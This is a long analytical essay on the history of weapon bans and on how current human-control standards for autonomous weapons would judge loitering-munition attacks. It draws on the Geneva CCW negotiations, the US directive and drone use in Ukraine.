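Price attributes the restraint to a taboo. Watts recounts that many people saw gas as treacherous as well as deadly, as they had long seen poison. Such feelings don't necessarily depend on how much suffering a weapon causes. Legro mentions that the Allies accepted burning Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flame-throwers, while some thought it illegitimate to gas them there. But the taboo did not stop Britain from planning to use gas against invaders, or the United States from considering it for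 an invasion of Japan. Scharre and Lamberth think attitudes hardened after the war because the great powers had fought a total war without gas, which would make the taboo partly a result of the restraint it is supposed to explain.

Fear, habit or disgust might make an army want to hold back, and Schelling's focal point, "no gas", gave it a clear place to stop. Scharre and Lamberth accordingly call the 1925 treaty helpful but not decisive. They add that governments could keep gas in central stores, out of the hands of junior officers who might have used it on their own initiative. It is much harder to keep a drone's search time out of junior officers' control.

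Even when the line was clear, governments still needed to know whether the enemy had crossed it. In 1942 Stalin feared a German gas attack, and Churchill promised to retaliate against Germany if one came. This alarmed the British chiefs of staff, who had no way to check a Soviet report of an attack and might have started a gas war on the basis of an unverified one.

The record since 1945 also suggests that whether the line holds depends on who the target is. According to *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), a post on the historian's blog ACOUP, Saddam Hussein's Iraq carried out the largest burst of chemical attacks since the First World War, mostly in its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988. Both countries had joined the Geneva Protocol. The next large-scale user was the Syrian government, whose targets were mostly civilians with no gas masks and no gas to fire back.

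### Tear gas at the edge of the line

Even "no gas" was not a completely clear line, because governments disagreed about whether the Geneva Protocol covered tear gas. Britain said in 1930 that it did. In 1970, after its forces had begun using a newer tear gas called CS in Northern Ireland, Britain announced that CS fell outside the protocol because it was less harmful than the older kinds.

The largest test came in Vietnam. The United States, which had not yet joined the protocol, acknowledged in 1965 that its side was using tear gas there. Officials defended it as a humane way to deal with fighters hiding among civilians. As the war went on, American troops also used it to drive enemy soldiers out of tunnels and bunkers, sometimes into the path of shells and bullets, so a chemical introduced to save lives was also being used to help kill. In 1969 the United Nations General Assembly voted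 80 to 3, with the United States opposed, that the protocol covered all chemical agents in war, including tear gas.

American forces in Vietnam used tear gas but did not move on to lethal gas. Schelling had feared that one exception would make the next easier, but here the limit moved to another difference in kind, between gas meant to kill and gas meant to irritate. This was not a hard test of the limit, since the North Vietnamese could do little to retaliate with gas and the Americans had plenty of other weapons.

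In April 1975, as the United States joined the protocol, President Gerald Ford issued Executive Order 11850, which renounced the first use of riot-control agents in war except "in defensive military modes to save lives". The examples included controlling rioting prisoners, rescuing downed aircrews and dealing with attackers who hid behind civilians. Deciding what counts as "defensive" takes judgment, but the order also required the president's approval in advance, so a local commander could not decide alone.

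The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids the use of riot-control agents "as a method of warfare" but allows police to use them. A soldier whose trench fills with gas may be unable to tell an irritant from something lethal, and the gas war of 1915 began with tear gas. That is a reason for the stricter rule in war, though Scharre and Lamberth call it perverse that a government may use a gas on rioters but not on enemy soldiers. The convention does not define "method of warfare", and the United States has kept Ford's exceptions.

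The war in Ukraine has again tested the limits of the ban on chemical weapons. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using riot-control agents and chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. Russia denied it. That November the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons reported finding CS, a riot-control agent, in samples from a Ukrainian trench, but did not say who had used it.

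A line can evidently be clear at its centre even if its edge is disputed, since nobody argues that a nerve agent doesn't count as gas. The disputed area is much wider for human control, so an army could change a great deal about its drones without clearly crossing the line.

### Blinding lasers

The ban on blinding lasers is often cited as a rule that has worked. Sweden proposed one during the original negotiations on the CCW, but other governments rejected it, partly because they feared losing the lasers that measure distances and mark targets. In 1995 they adopted a narrower protocol, which bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye but lets armies use lasers for other purposes, including dazzling an enemy temporarily. Watts records that 104 states had joined it by 2015. Scharre and Lamberth, writing in 2022, knew of no army that had fielded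 such a weapon.

This line is less clear than it looks. It depends on what the designers intended, so of two equally powerful lasers, one could be banned and the other lawful. A soldier blinded by a laser could not easily tell whether the weapon was banned or was a lawful one used carelessly. The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has the same weakness.

The ban on blinding lasers may have held more because the weapon adds little than because the wording is clear. Watts argues that a blinding laser has no significant advantage over other weapons that fire directly at what they can see, and reaches no target that those weapons cannot. Armies can also get much of the same effect lawfully, since dazzling is allowed. Few armies have had a strong reason to break the ban, so it has not been tested much.

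### What surveys of past bans found

Scharre and Lamberth looked for more general patterns in the history of attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the ban on cluster munitions. They summarised these attempts in a table of 44 entries, recording for each the kind of limit, whether it was legally binding, its motive and how well it worked. They counted a limit as successful if it restrained states' behaviour, even with some violations.

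They attribute a limit's success to whether states want it and whether it is feasible. Whether states want it depends on the weapon's military value, weighed against how horrible or destabilising states think the weapon is. Feasibility depends on how clear the limit is, whether armies can comply and check that others are complying, and how many states have to agree. Military value matters most to whether states want a limit, and clarity is essential to making it work. Legal status seems to matter little, because states have broken binding treaties and kept informal understandings.

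Their table supports the case for simple bans. It lists 17 outright bans on using a weapon, not counting ancient rules whose effects are unknown, and they judged 13 of the 17 at least broadly successful. Three other entries only regulated a weapon's use, and none was a clear success. The 1980 rules on incendiary weapons, which restrict attacks in populated areas, had mixed results, and armies have continued to use such weapons there. These verdicts are the analysts' own, and some entries overlap.

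Complicated rules have done better in peacetime. The United States and the Soviet Union kept to detailed limits on missiles for years, but only two governments had to agree, and the treaties governed what they built and deployed, not how they fought.

Some apparently simple bans have complications too. Members of the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions agree never to use them "under any circumstances", but the treaty's definition excludes certain shells with fewer than ten submunitions. Scharre and Lamberth think the drafters understood the power of a total ban and put the exceptions in the definition.

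An older ban shows that the purpose of a rule can outlast its numerical limit, even when the limit is clearer. In 1868 European governments agreed at St Petersburg not to use exploding or inflammable projectiles that weighed less than 400 grams. Armies now routinely fire small grenades and tracer rounds below that weight, but they have generally not adopted bullets meant to explode inside a person, which the ban was meant to prevent.

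Watts lists six features that make a weapon easier or harder to regulate. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whose work Scharre and Lamberth summarise, names eight factors that affect a ban. The table compares the main factors on the three lists.

| Factor | Scharre and Lamberth | Watts | Crootof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cruelty or harm to civilians | Yes | Yes | Yes |
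| Clarity of the rule | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ability to check compliance | Yes | No | No |
| Number of states needed, or which ones join | Yes | No | Yes |
| Earlier rules on similar weapons | Yes | No | Yes |
| Public campaigns or stigma | No | Yes | Yes |
| How widely armies already use the weapon | No | Yes | No |

Watts leaves clarity off his list because he was comparing weapons, not the wording of rules, but he explains much of the same history without it. In his account, a weapon resists regulation if it reaches enemies that other weapons cannot or promises to win wars, and if many armies have already built it into their operations. Crootof includes clarity, in the form of a narrow ban that clearly defines what it permits. But she and Watts both treat effectiveness as arguably the most important factor.

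### Clear bans on weapons that armies could spare

Many of the successful bans covered weapons that armies did not much want, such as blinding lasers and weapons that wound with fragments invisible to X-rays. These fragments disable a soldier no better than ordinary ones. If nobody uses such a weapon, it is hard to tell whether the ban restrained armies or they simply had no interest in it.

A weapon's low military value may also make the rule against it clearer. Governments can easily accept a total ban on a weapon they do not need, but they ask for exceptions when they do need it, and the rule fills with conditions. Clear rules would then last longer than vague ones because they cover less useful weapons, even if clarity itself did nothing to help them last.

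A better test would compare a clear rule with a complicated one for the same weapon, and the history of landmines comes close to that. The CCW's 1980 protocol allowed anti-personnel mines but restricted where and how armies could lay them. Many armies ignored it, and by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibited anti-personnel mines altogether. By 2022 it had 164 members, and states had removed or destroyed over 53 million stockpiled mines.

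The clear rule may not explain this success, because the governments that joined the treaty were the ones most willing to give up their mines. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2022 Russian forces laid at least seven types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, announced that they were leaving the treaty because they might need mines to defend themselves. The clear rule did not stop them from leaving once they feared a major war, but it did oblige them to leave openly, with six months' notice. Under the older rules, they could have laid mines and argued about whether their precautions were "feasible".

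The medieval crossbow ban is a clearer warning that a simple rule can fail when a weapon is useful enough. In 1139 a church council forbade using crossbows against Christians, on threat of expulsion from the church. But the crossbow let a hastily trained commoner kill an armoured knight, and within a few decades it was in widespread use.

Low military value doesn't fully explain why armies rarely use gas. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the threat of gas alone forces an enemy to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. They argue that far more armies would use gas if usefulness were all that counted. Governments value nuclear weapons highly, but they have not used them in war since 1945 either. The fear of retaliation is so great, though, that it is hard to say how much the clarity of the line adds to that restraint.

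Scholars also disagree about how well some bans have lasted. Scharre and Lamberth count the 1899 ban on expanding bullets as a success on the battlefield. Lena Trabucco, of the University of Copenhagen's Centre for Military Studies, cites the regulation of those bullets as an example of how fragile the law is when enforcement is weak. She thinks the Chemical Weapons Convention is stronger because it has robust institutions and a taboo behind it, which clear treaty wording alone does not provide.

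The evidence that clear lines help is strongest where both sides already preferred mutual restraint and needed to know where to stop, as Britain and Germany did with gas. There is little evidence that clear wording can stop an army from using a weapon it believes it needs to survive.

Armies are much less likely to regard autonomous weapons as dispensable. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, applied his criteria to them and concluded that governments were unlikely to accept meaningful new rules soon, mainly because nobody was sure how effective the weapons would be. Russia has since used the V2U drone in battle. If drones like it prove effective, that uncertainty will disappear, but by Watts's criteria a weapon that works and that armies already rely on is even harder to regulate.

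## What the human-control standards require

Governments have promised human control without waiting for a treaty. The United States has written a standard into its military policy, Britain and China have each described weapons they would find unacceptable, and the CCW's parties have agreed on a text that creates no new legal duties. Campaigners, lawyers and philosophers have also tried to work out what would make human control "meaningful". Most of these standards describe what people should consider before they use an autonomous weapon, but few identify an attack that would plainly break the rule.

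### The American directive

The American standard is in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but its glossary does not define "appropriate". Because the clause governs design, a weapon can meet it if people are able to exercise judgment. The clause does not specify when in an attack they must do so.

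In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, the US government argued that "appropriate" human judgment is a flexible standard because no fixed level suits every situation. The right level may differ between weapons, between kinds of warfare and even between the functions of a single weapon, some of which a computer may perform better than a person. On this view, an officer can exercise judgment by deciding whether to launch a weapon, where and against what, without steering it or approving each shot.

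The directive therefore allows an armed service to develop and field a weapon that selects its own targets, including people, if the right officials approve it. It does not require a human in the loop or ban any kind of weapon.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are involved both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. They check that the design allows appropriate judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. They also check that the weapon will stop or ask an operator for further instructions if it cannot keep to its commander's intended time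 and area.

Many of these checks also involve matters of degree. Testing has to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The services have to minimise the consequences of failures, but under the directive this means reducing them to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review: semi-autonomous weapons; autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment; and supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles and select only equipment as targets. A ship's automatic gun can shoot down missiles under this last exemption, but it would need the review if it also selected people. The distinction between equipment and people is unusually sharp for this directive, but it determines who has to approve a weapon,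 not whether anyone may use it.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets "substantially differ" from those that officials approved. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", and the directive sets no time limit on the waiver. A government fighting a major war could easily show urgent need. The waiver covers only the review, so the duty to allow appropriate human judgment would remain, but that duty is the vaguest part of the standard.

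### What would make control "meaningful"

Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty article that requires states to review the legality of new weapons, started from two premises. One is that a machine should not apply force without any human control. The other is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts him to, without understanding the situation, does not really have control. These premises rule out the two extremes but don't settle the cases in between.

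Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set out what human control requires in a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36. They wanted the technology to be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its users should have accurate information about the result they want, how the weapon works and where they are using it. People should make their judgments in time and be able to intervene in time, and someone should be accountable for what happens. An army could use these elements as a checklist, but each is a matter of degree. A weapon might misidentify one object in a hundred or one in a thousand, and Roff and Moyes did not say which error rate would count as reliable.

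The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more abstract test in 2018, with two conditions based on a theory of moral responsibility. Under "tracking", the whole system, including the people in it, has to respond to the moral reasons that matter to its designers and users, and to the relevant facts around it. If a commander would hold fire because a school bus had stopped beside the target, the system should hold fire too. Under "tracing", at least one person involved in designing or using the system has to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

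This test does not depend on how directly a person is involved in each strike. An operator who approves every strike without understanding what the screen shows could fail it, and a weapon that nobody supervises could pass if it reliably stopped whenever its commander would have wanted it to.

Daniele Amoroso, an Italian lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, an Italian philosopher, start from three roles that a human should be able to fill: acting as a fail-safe when the machine goes wrong, bearing responsibility for breaches of the law, and making the moral decision to use force against another person. They accept that different weapons may need different kinds of control, and they use a scale of five levels. At the first level, which gives humans the most control, a person chooses the target. At the second, software suggests targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, software selects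 a target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it. At the fifth, software selects and attacks targets without human involvement.

Unlike the others, their model requires the higher levels of control by default, because nobody can fully predict how an autonomous weapon will behave. States can allow a lower level only through an international agreement on a specific weapon and a specific use, so an officer who thinks his drone is reliable enough cannot grant himself an exception. Negotiators would still have to use judgment in writing the exceptions, but they would do so before the attack, and the enemy could read them.

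### British and Chinese wording

Since 2022, British policy has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Britain elaborated on this at the final session of the CCW's expert group, held from 31 August to 4 September 2026. According to an unofficial transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the British delegate wanted people to make the judgments that the law requires and to put them into effect through "measures of control". Some would govern people and others the machine. When Portugal insisted that control must be inherently human, she replied that human mechanisms were "only one facet of the broader set of controls".

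The British approach makes it easier to see how an officer who never touches a weapon might still control it, for example through its software limits, the rules for its use and the training of its crew. But how much of each is enough depends on "context", so the policy gives an outsider few criteria for judging an attack.

China has taken almost the opposite approach. In papers for the CCW in 2018 and 2022, it described an unacceptable autonomous weapon as having five features. The weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention at any stage of its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills regardless of conditions or targets, and learns from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, which is the natural reading, the category is fairly clear but nearly empty, because few armies would want a weapon that they could not stop and that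 killed regardless of target. China's 2022 paper described an acceptable weapon as one that stays under human control, obeys the laws of war and lets people suspend it at any time. Many weapons would fall between the two descriptions.

### The text agreed in Geneva

The CCW's expert group worked for more than two years from a draft that its chair kept revising. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), comes closest to a detailed standard. It prohibits the use of lethal autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", much like the British phrase, and lists measures that states "should" take to ensure it:

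- Limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can make on its own.
- Prevent the system from significantly changing its mission without a human.
- Make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.
- Keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The draft names the engagement window and the target class, two of the things an army can loosen, but it gives no figure for either. At the final session, the ICRC's delegate defended the measures against states that wanted them weaker by arguing that they were already general. She pointed out that they set no maximum area or time, and that some required only that a user "can" limit the weapon, without requiring the user to do so.

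Delegates also disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory. In the United Nations transcript, Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" risked making the safeguards optional. The ICRC considered every measure necessary, though the details would vary from case to case. Canada did not regard them as obligations and wanted states to be able to choose according to their circumstances. All three could have accepted the same list of measures and still disagreed about whether an army had to follow all of it.

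The chair proposed replacing "human judgement and control", the phrase in earlier drafts, with "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could suggest that people had to control the weapon continuously. In its view, people could exercise judgment by designing the system, planning the mission and deciding to activate the system. Greece accepted the new phrase on the understanding that humans would still exercise the control. The chair used the new phrase when he presented the adopted report a few days later, according to another United Nations transcript.

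One proposed amendment called for people to "retain the capacity to give effect to" their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this seemed to require constant control, which contradicted the idea of autonomy and was impossible in air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds. Lack of time is a good objection for air defence, but a less persuasive one for a drone that spends two hours looking for something to attack.

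The adopted report dropped earlier references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which are close to what Roff and Moyes had asked of the technology. It also cut ethical considerations and the references to design and development. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the report. At the later meeting, Austria regretted that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

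The surviving text includes a fairly broad description of the weapons. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Aurel Sari, quotes it as covering a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Earlier drafts had required the components to be functionally integrated. Sari thinks the looser word "combination" may bring in non-weapon parts of a targeting network, such as a distant sensor, merely because they could contribute to an autonomous strike. The combination might also change from one attack to the next. In such a network, it may be hard to say in advance which system needs human control.

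The Peruvian diplomat who chaired the CCW review conference's committee on the subject had proposed negotiating a treaty, with fifteen days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that a group of seven countries had wanted the draft a year earlier. In November 2026 the conference agreed to neither plan and instead gave the expert group its two-year mandate to draft an instrument that may or may not be binding.

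The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist. But the CCW needs consensus, and the United States preferred voluntary norms while Russia maintained that existing law was enough. The mandate also leaves open how much control the text should require and whether it should set any numerical limits.

### One radar hunt under every standard

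Suppose a crew sends a loitering munition to search 100 square kilometres for two hours and strike any air-defence radar it finds. Like the Harpy, it compares the signals it detects with a library of enemy radar signals, and nobody approves the strike. If the area is a ten-kilometre square, a lorry travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could cross it in 15 minutes. The traffic around a radar could change completely several times before the munition strikes.

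| Standard | Result | Further fact needed |
|---|---|---|
| American directive | Autonomous, so it needs senior review; no verdict on whether the judgment is "appropriate" | Whether officials have approved this use or waived the review |
| Article 36's premises | Some human control exists; no verdict on whether it is enough | What the crew understood about the weapon and the area |
| Roff and Moyes | No verdict | Error rate, quality of intelligence, ability to call off the attack, who is accountable |
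| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Depends on the surroundings | Whether civilians could be near a radar, and whether the system would respond to them |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Not allowed by default | Whether states have agreed on an exception |
| British policy | No verdict | Which judgments people made, and what the context required |
| Chinese definition | Not an unacceptable weapon | Whether people can suspend it at any time, which would help make it acceptable |
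| CCW report of 2026 | A lethal autonomous weapon; no verdict on this use | Whether the crew can anticipate and limit its effects |

Most of the standards can classify the weapon. It is autonomous under the description in Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) because its sensors determine the exact target. It is also autonomous under the American directive and the CCW chair's explanation in a United Nations transcript, because "any air-defence radar" is a type of target, not a specific group of targets.

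Judging whether the standards allow the munition is much harder than classifying it. The American exemption for supervised weapons would not apply even if an operator were watching, because the munition is hunting for radars, not defending anything, so the directive requires a senior review. Once officials have approved this kind of mission, the limit on time and area adds little, because the commander intended the munition to hunt for two hours over 100 square kilometres.

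The tracking condition is more demanding because it requires a weapon to respond to the reasons a commander would have for not striking. A commander who learned that a radar stood beside an apartment block might decide not to attack it. A munition that only listens for radar signals cannot detect the residents, so it would attack anyway unless someone was watching and could stop it. In an empty desert, there might be no such reason to hold back. The same munition with the same settings could therefore be under meaningful human control in the desert but not near a town. This makes ethical sense, but nobody could apply the condition without knowing the area where the munition would be used.

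Amoroso and Tamburrini's model is the only one that clearly prohibits the attack. It does so because no person chose the particular radar and states have not agreed on an exception for radar hunters. The officer's confidence in the signal library and the length of the search make no difference.

China's definition leads about as clearly to the opposite conclusion. The munition can kill, and nobody intervenes after launch, but it is not unacceptable because it attacks only radars and does not learn new behaviour in flight. If jamming prevented the crew from suspending the attack, the munition would not meet China's description of an acceptable weapon either.

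The crew would meet several of the measures in the December 2025 draft. They have specified a type of target, a duration and a perimeter, and a munition with one warhead can make only one attack. They would also need a way to deactivate the munition, or a self-destruct mechanism, and enough knowledge of the area to anticipate the effects. A lawyer could use the draft to find out what was missing, but not to determine whether two hours was too long.

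The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed stricter limits, and the attack would probably satisfy two of them. The first would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence. The second would restrict other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", which are things that are military whatever anyone is doing with them, such as tanks. The ICRC's examples include military radars. A bus that soldiers have borrowed may be a civilian object again by the time a weapon reaches it, but an air-defence radar is very unlikely to become one. The remaining concern is what else the strike might hit.

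If the crew doubled both the area and the time, that alone would not change any result in the table. The American officials might require a new review if the mission "substantially" differed from the approved one, and a larger area might contain more civilians, but no standard sets a numerical limit that the crew would have exceeded. The clearest standards either forbid the weapon to choose a target or accept nearly any weapon that someone can stop, and neither kind limits the hours.

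### Whether "meaningful" is empty

Results like these give some support to Arthur Holland Michel's 2026 charge that the word "meaningful" is empty. States can easily endorse a word that rules out almost nothing. Russia, for example, wants each state to choose its own forms of control. In a single statement to the CCW meeting in September 2026, it said that human control was important for complying with the law and opposed new restrictions.

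Supporters of the standard can reply to critics that human control means a set of processes, not a physical grip on the weapon. These processes are testing the weapon, training its crew, studying the area, choosing the targets and the time, keeping some means of stopping the attack where possible, and holding people responsible afterwards. The ICRC made a related point at the final session, saying that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Artillery gunners, for example, cannot recall a shell, but they control what it does by choosing where and when to fire.

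The comparison with artillery has a weakness, because gunners choose where the shell will land, while the crew of a radar-hunting munition chooses only the area it will search. But the reply does show that "meaningful control" rules some conduct out. An army that had never tested its signal library, or that launched munitions over a city it knew nothing about, would fail any reasonable test of it. An inspector with access to the army's records could identify and explain the failure.

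The standard is much weaker against an army that carries out every process a little less thoroughly than before. The army can shorten the training, accept older intelligence or test the software on fewer signals, and still show that it has a process at each stage. Officers can learn from the list what to think about, but neither they nor anyone watching them can tell from it when they have gone too far.

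## Longer engagement windows and wider target classes

The length of the engagement window and the breadth of the target class largely determine how many attacks one human decision can lead to. Most of the recent evidence that armies are lengthening the window and widening the class comes from the war in Ukraine, although some of that evidence comes from companies that make the drones.

### From seconds to hours

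The engagement window is shortest when a drone loses its radio link just before it hits. A pilot normally steers an attack drone by watching video from its camera. Near the target, the pilot may lose the video because a jammer drowns out the signal or because the drone is flying so low that hills or buildings block the signal. Terminal guidance is meant to solve this problem. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and if the link then fails, software keeps that vehicle in the centre of the picture and steers the drone into it. At 100 kilometres an hour, the last 500 metres take 18 seconds.

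A person has chosen the vehicle, so the drone counts as semi-autonomous. Drones on both sides in Ukraine sometimes complete the final seconds of an attack on their own, according to January reporting summarised in Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026). Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the final stage was the only one in which either army had used machine vision on a large scale before that summer. In September, McAuliffe wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them was plausible within a few years.

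Even terminal guidance seems to conflict with Ukraine's official position. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI "during the final stage of target interception", which is when terminal guidance works. The rule may cover only the choice of target, but if it covers guidance too, Ukrainian units are already breaking it.

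The window can lengthen from there without anyone deciding to build an autonomous weapon. Suppose the marked truck drives behind a barn just after the link fails. The software can abort the attack, or look for the truck again and accept the next vehicle that resembles it closely enough. Engineers who want to waste fewer drones have a reason to let it search longer and accept a looser match. The instruction can gradually change from "hit that truck" to "hit a truck like that one" to "hit any truck".

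Enemy jamming also lengthens the time a drone flies alone. If jamming begins 5 kilometres from the target instead of 500 metres, that time is three minutes. If it begins 40 kilometres away, the time is 24 minutes, and the pilot will probably lose contact before the drone's camera can see the target. In an April 2026 paper, the American policy group ARI calls lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, because a drone that cannot act alone is useless once the enemy jams it. ARI also points out that nobody can call off an attack after communications are lost.

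Some Ukrainian drones can already work on either side of this boundary. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), soldiers of the Khartiia brigade describe their Bumblebee drones, made by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. The drone's software can recognise a target from a stored library, lock on and complete the attack, with or without a pilot and under jamming. The soldiers' account is more credible than an advertisement because they use the drone and don't sell it, but it leaves open how often a drone has chosen the target itself.

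Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 quadcopter drone attack on airfields deep inside Russia, raises a similar question. According to Just Security, operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, but each drone could correct its course after losing the signal, and could identify and rank targets with its own computer vision. This account of the drones' capabilities doesn't establish how many of them finished the attack alone, or whether any chose an aircraft that its operator had not.

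Radar-hunting munitions such as the Harpy have the longest engagement windows, and for decades this was easier to accept because their target class was narrow. A camera-guided drone that searched for hours would encounter far more things it could mistake for a target.

### Eight hours in ten steps

An invented example gives a sense of the numbers. A drone hunts for military vehicles, and nobody approves its strikes. It searches 10 square kilometres an hour, in an area with five civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and its software mistakes 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles for targets. The expected number of false matches is

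area searched per hour × hours × civilian vehicles per square kilometre × share mistaken

This comes to 10 × 5 × 0.01 = 0.5 false matches per hour. If false matches are independent and their expected number is m, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−m).

| Engagement window | Civilian vehicles seen | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 12.5 | 0.125 | 12% |
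| 20 minutes | 17 | 0.17 | 15% |
| 30 minutes | 25 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 45 minutes | 37.5 | 0.375 | 31% |
| 1 hour | 50 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1½ hours | 75 | 0.75 | 53% |
| 2 hours | 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 3 hours | 150 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 4 hours | 200 | 2 | 86% |
| 6 hours | 300 | 3 | 95% |
| 8 hours | 400 | 4 | 98% |

None of the ten steps lengthens the engagement window by more than half, and an officer could give a sensible reason for each, such as a headwind or a more distant road. Together, the steps multiply the expected number of false matches by 32.

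An eight-hour search meets the American directive's time limit if the commander intends the search to last that long. Extending a fifteen-minute search to eight hours is surely a big enough change to need a new senior review, and extending it to twenty minutes is surely too small a change, but reasonable officials could set the threshold at one hour or at three.

The Geneva text requires people to be able to anticipate and limit the weapon's effects. This crew can partly anticipate them, because it expects about four false matches in eight hours, but it can't tell which vehicles the drone will mistake for targets or where they will be. The text doesn't specify which kind of foresight is enough. The British policy and Article 36's premises don't single out a step either, and China's definition permits every step as long as someone can stop the drone.

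Only two of the standards lead to a fairly definite answer, and both count against the search even before it is extended. Amoroso and Tamburrini's model forbids the fifteen-minute search by default. That search arguably also fails Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, since the drone already doesn't recognize that a vehicle is civilian in one case out of a hundred.

The older law of proportionality doesn't help much with the extensions. Suppose the drone also finds 0.8 real military vehicles per hour. It can then expect 0.2 real targets and 0.125 false ones in fifteen minutes, and 6.4 real and 4 false in eight hours, which is the same ratio. A lawyer might well reject that ratio from the start, but one who accepted it for the first fifteen minutes would find the same balance in the eighth hour, unless the later targets mattered less.

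The table assumes that the drone can attack repeatedly. A munition with a single warhead can attack only its first match, whether or not the match is correct. With the same numbers, the chance that it hits a civilian vehicle rises from about 11 per cent in fifteen minutes to about 38 per cent in eight hours, and would hardly rise after that. Thirty-two reusable drones that each searched a different area for fifteen minutes would together make four false matches on average, as many as one drone searching for eight hours. Limiting each drone's window therefore does little to reduce false matches if one order can launch any number of drones.

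More time could also make a drone safer if it had to recognise a vehicle as a target twice before attacking. If mistakes on the two looks were independent, it would misidentify only one civilian vehicle in 10,000, and its expected false matches over eight hours would fall to 0.04, fewer than in fifteen minutes with a single look. But the mistakes probably would not be independent. Software that mistakes a particular farm truck for a military one may well do so again from another angle, and may make the same mistake with every truck of that model.

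The 1 per cent figure might not hold for eight hours either. ARI warns that software trained on one kind of landscape can become much less accurate in another, without any warning to its operator. It gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do poorly over Germany or Russia. A drone that searches longer and farther is more likely to reach places its training images did not cover.

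### From missiles to people

The earliest autonomous weapons attacked targets that few other things resemble. The Phalanx gun, the Aegis system on American warships and the army's Patriot batteries can all engage incoming missiles, which approach fast and on a threatening course. Weapons that hunt for radars came next. ARI notes that the older systems follow fixed if-then rules, so engineers can work out afterwards why one fired.

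Weapons that target vehicles usually have to recognise them by their appearance, which they can do with machine learning. Software trained on thousands of images can pick out a hidden truck or a person, not just a jet in an empty sky. But it has to distinguish trucks and people from many more things that look similar, and engineers often can't trace why it made a mistake.

Appearance is no longer enough to identify a target when the targets are people. A tank remains a military object whoever is inside it, but a soldier in uniform may be wounded or trying to surrender, and a man in ordinary clothes may be fighting. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues that autonomous weapons may work in open sea or sky but not in close combat on the ground, where enemies hide among civilians. In Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos, then a US Army Ranger, had radio intercepts and reports of enemy movement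 from both his snipers and his machine-gunners. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that flagged contradictions in the reports might have helped, but that a human should still have made the decision. His case also shows that the wrong people can be shot even when a human decides.

A drone's target class can widen much faster than an older weapon's. A naval gun cannot start hunting lorries, but a drone with a camera might need only new software to do so. Small Wars Journal points out that armed forces generally write their rules for equipment whose abilities stay the same for years, while an update can expand what a drone does within a week of delivery.

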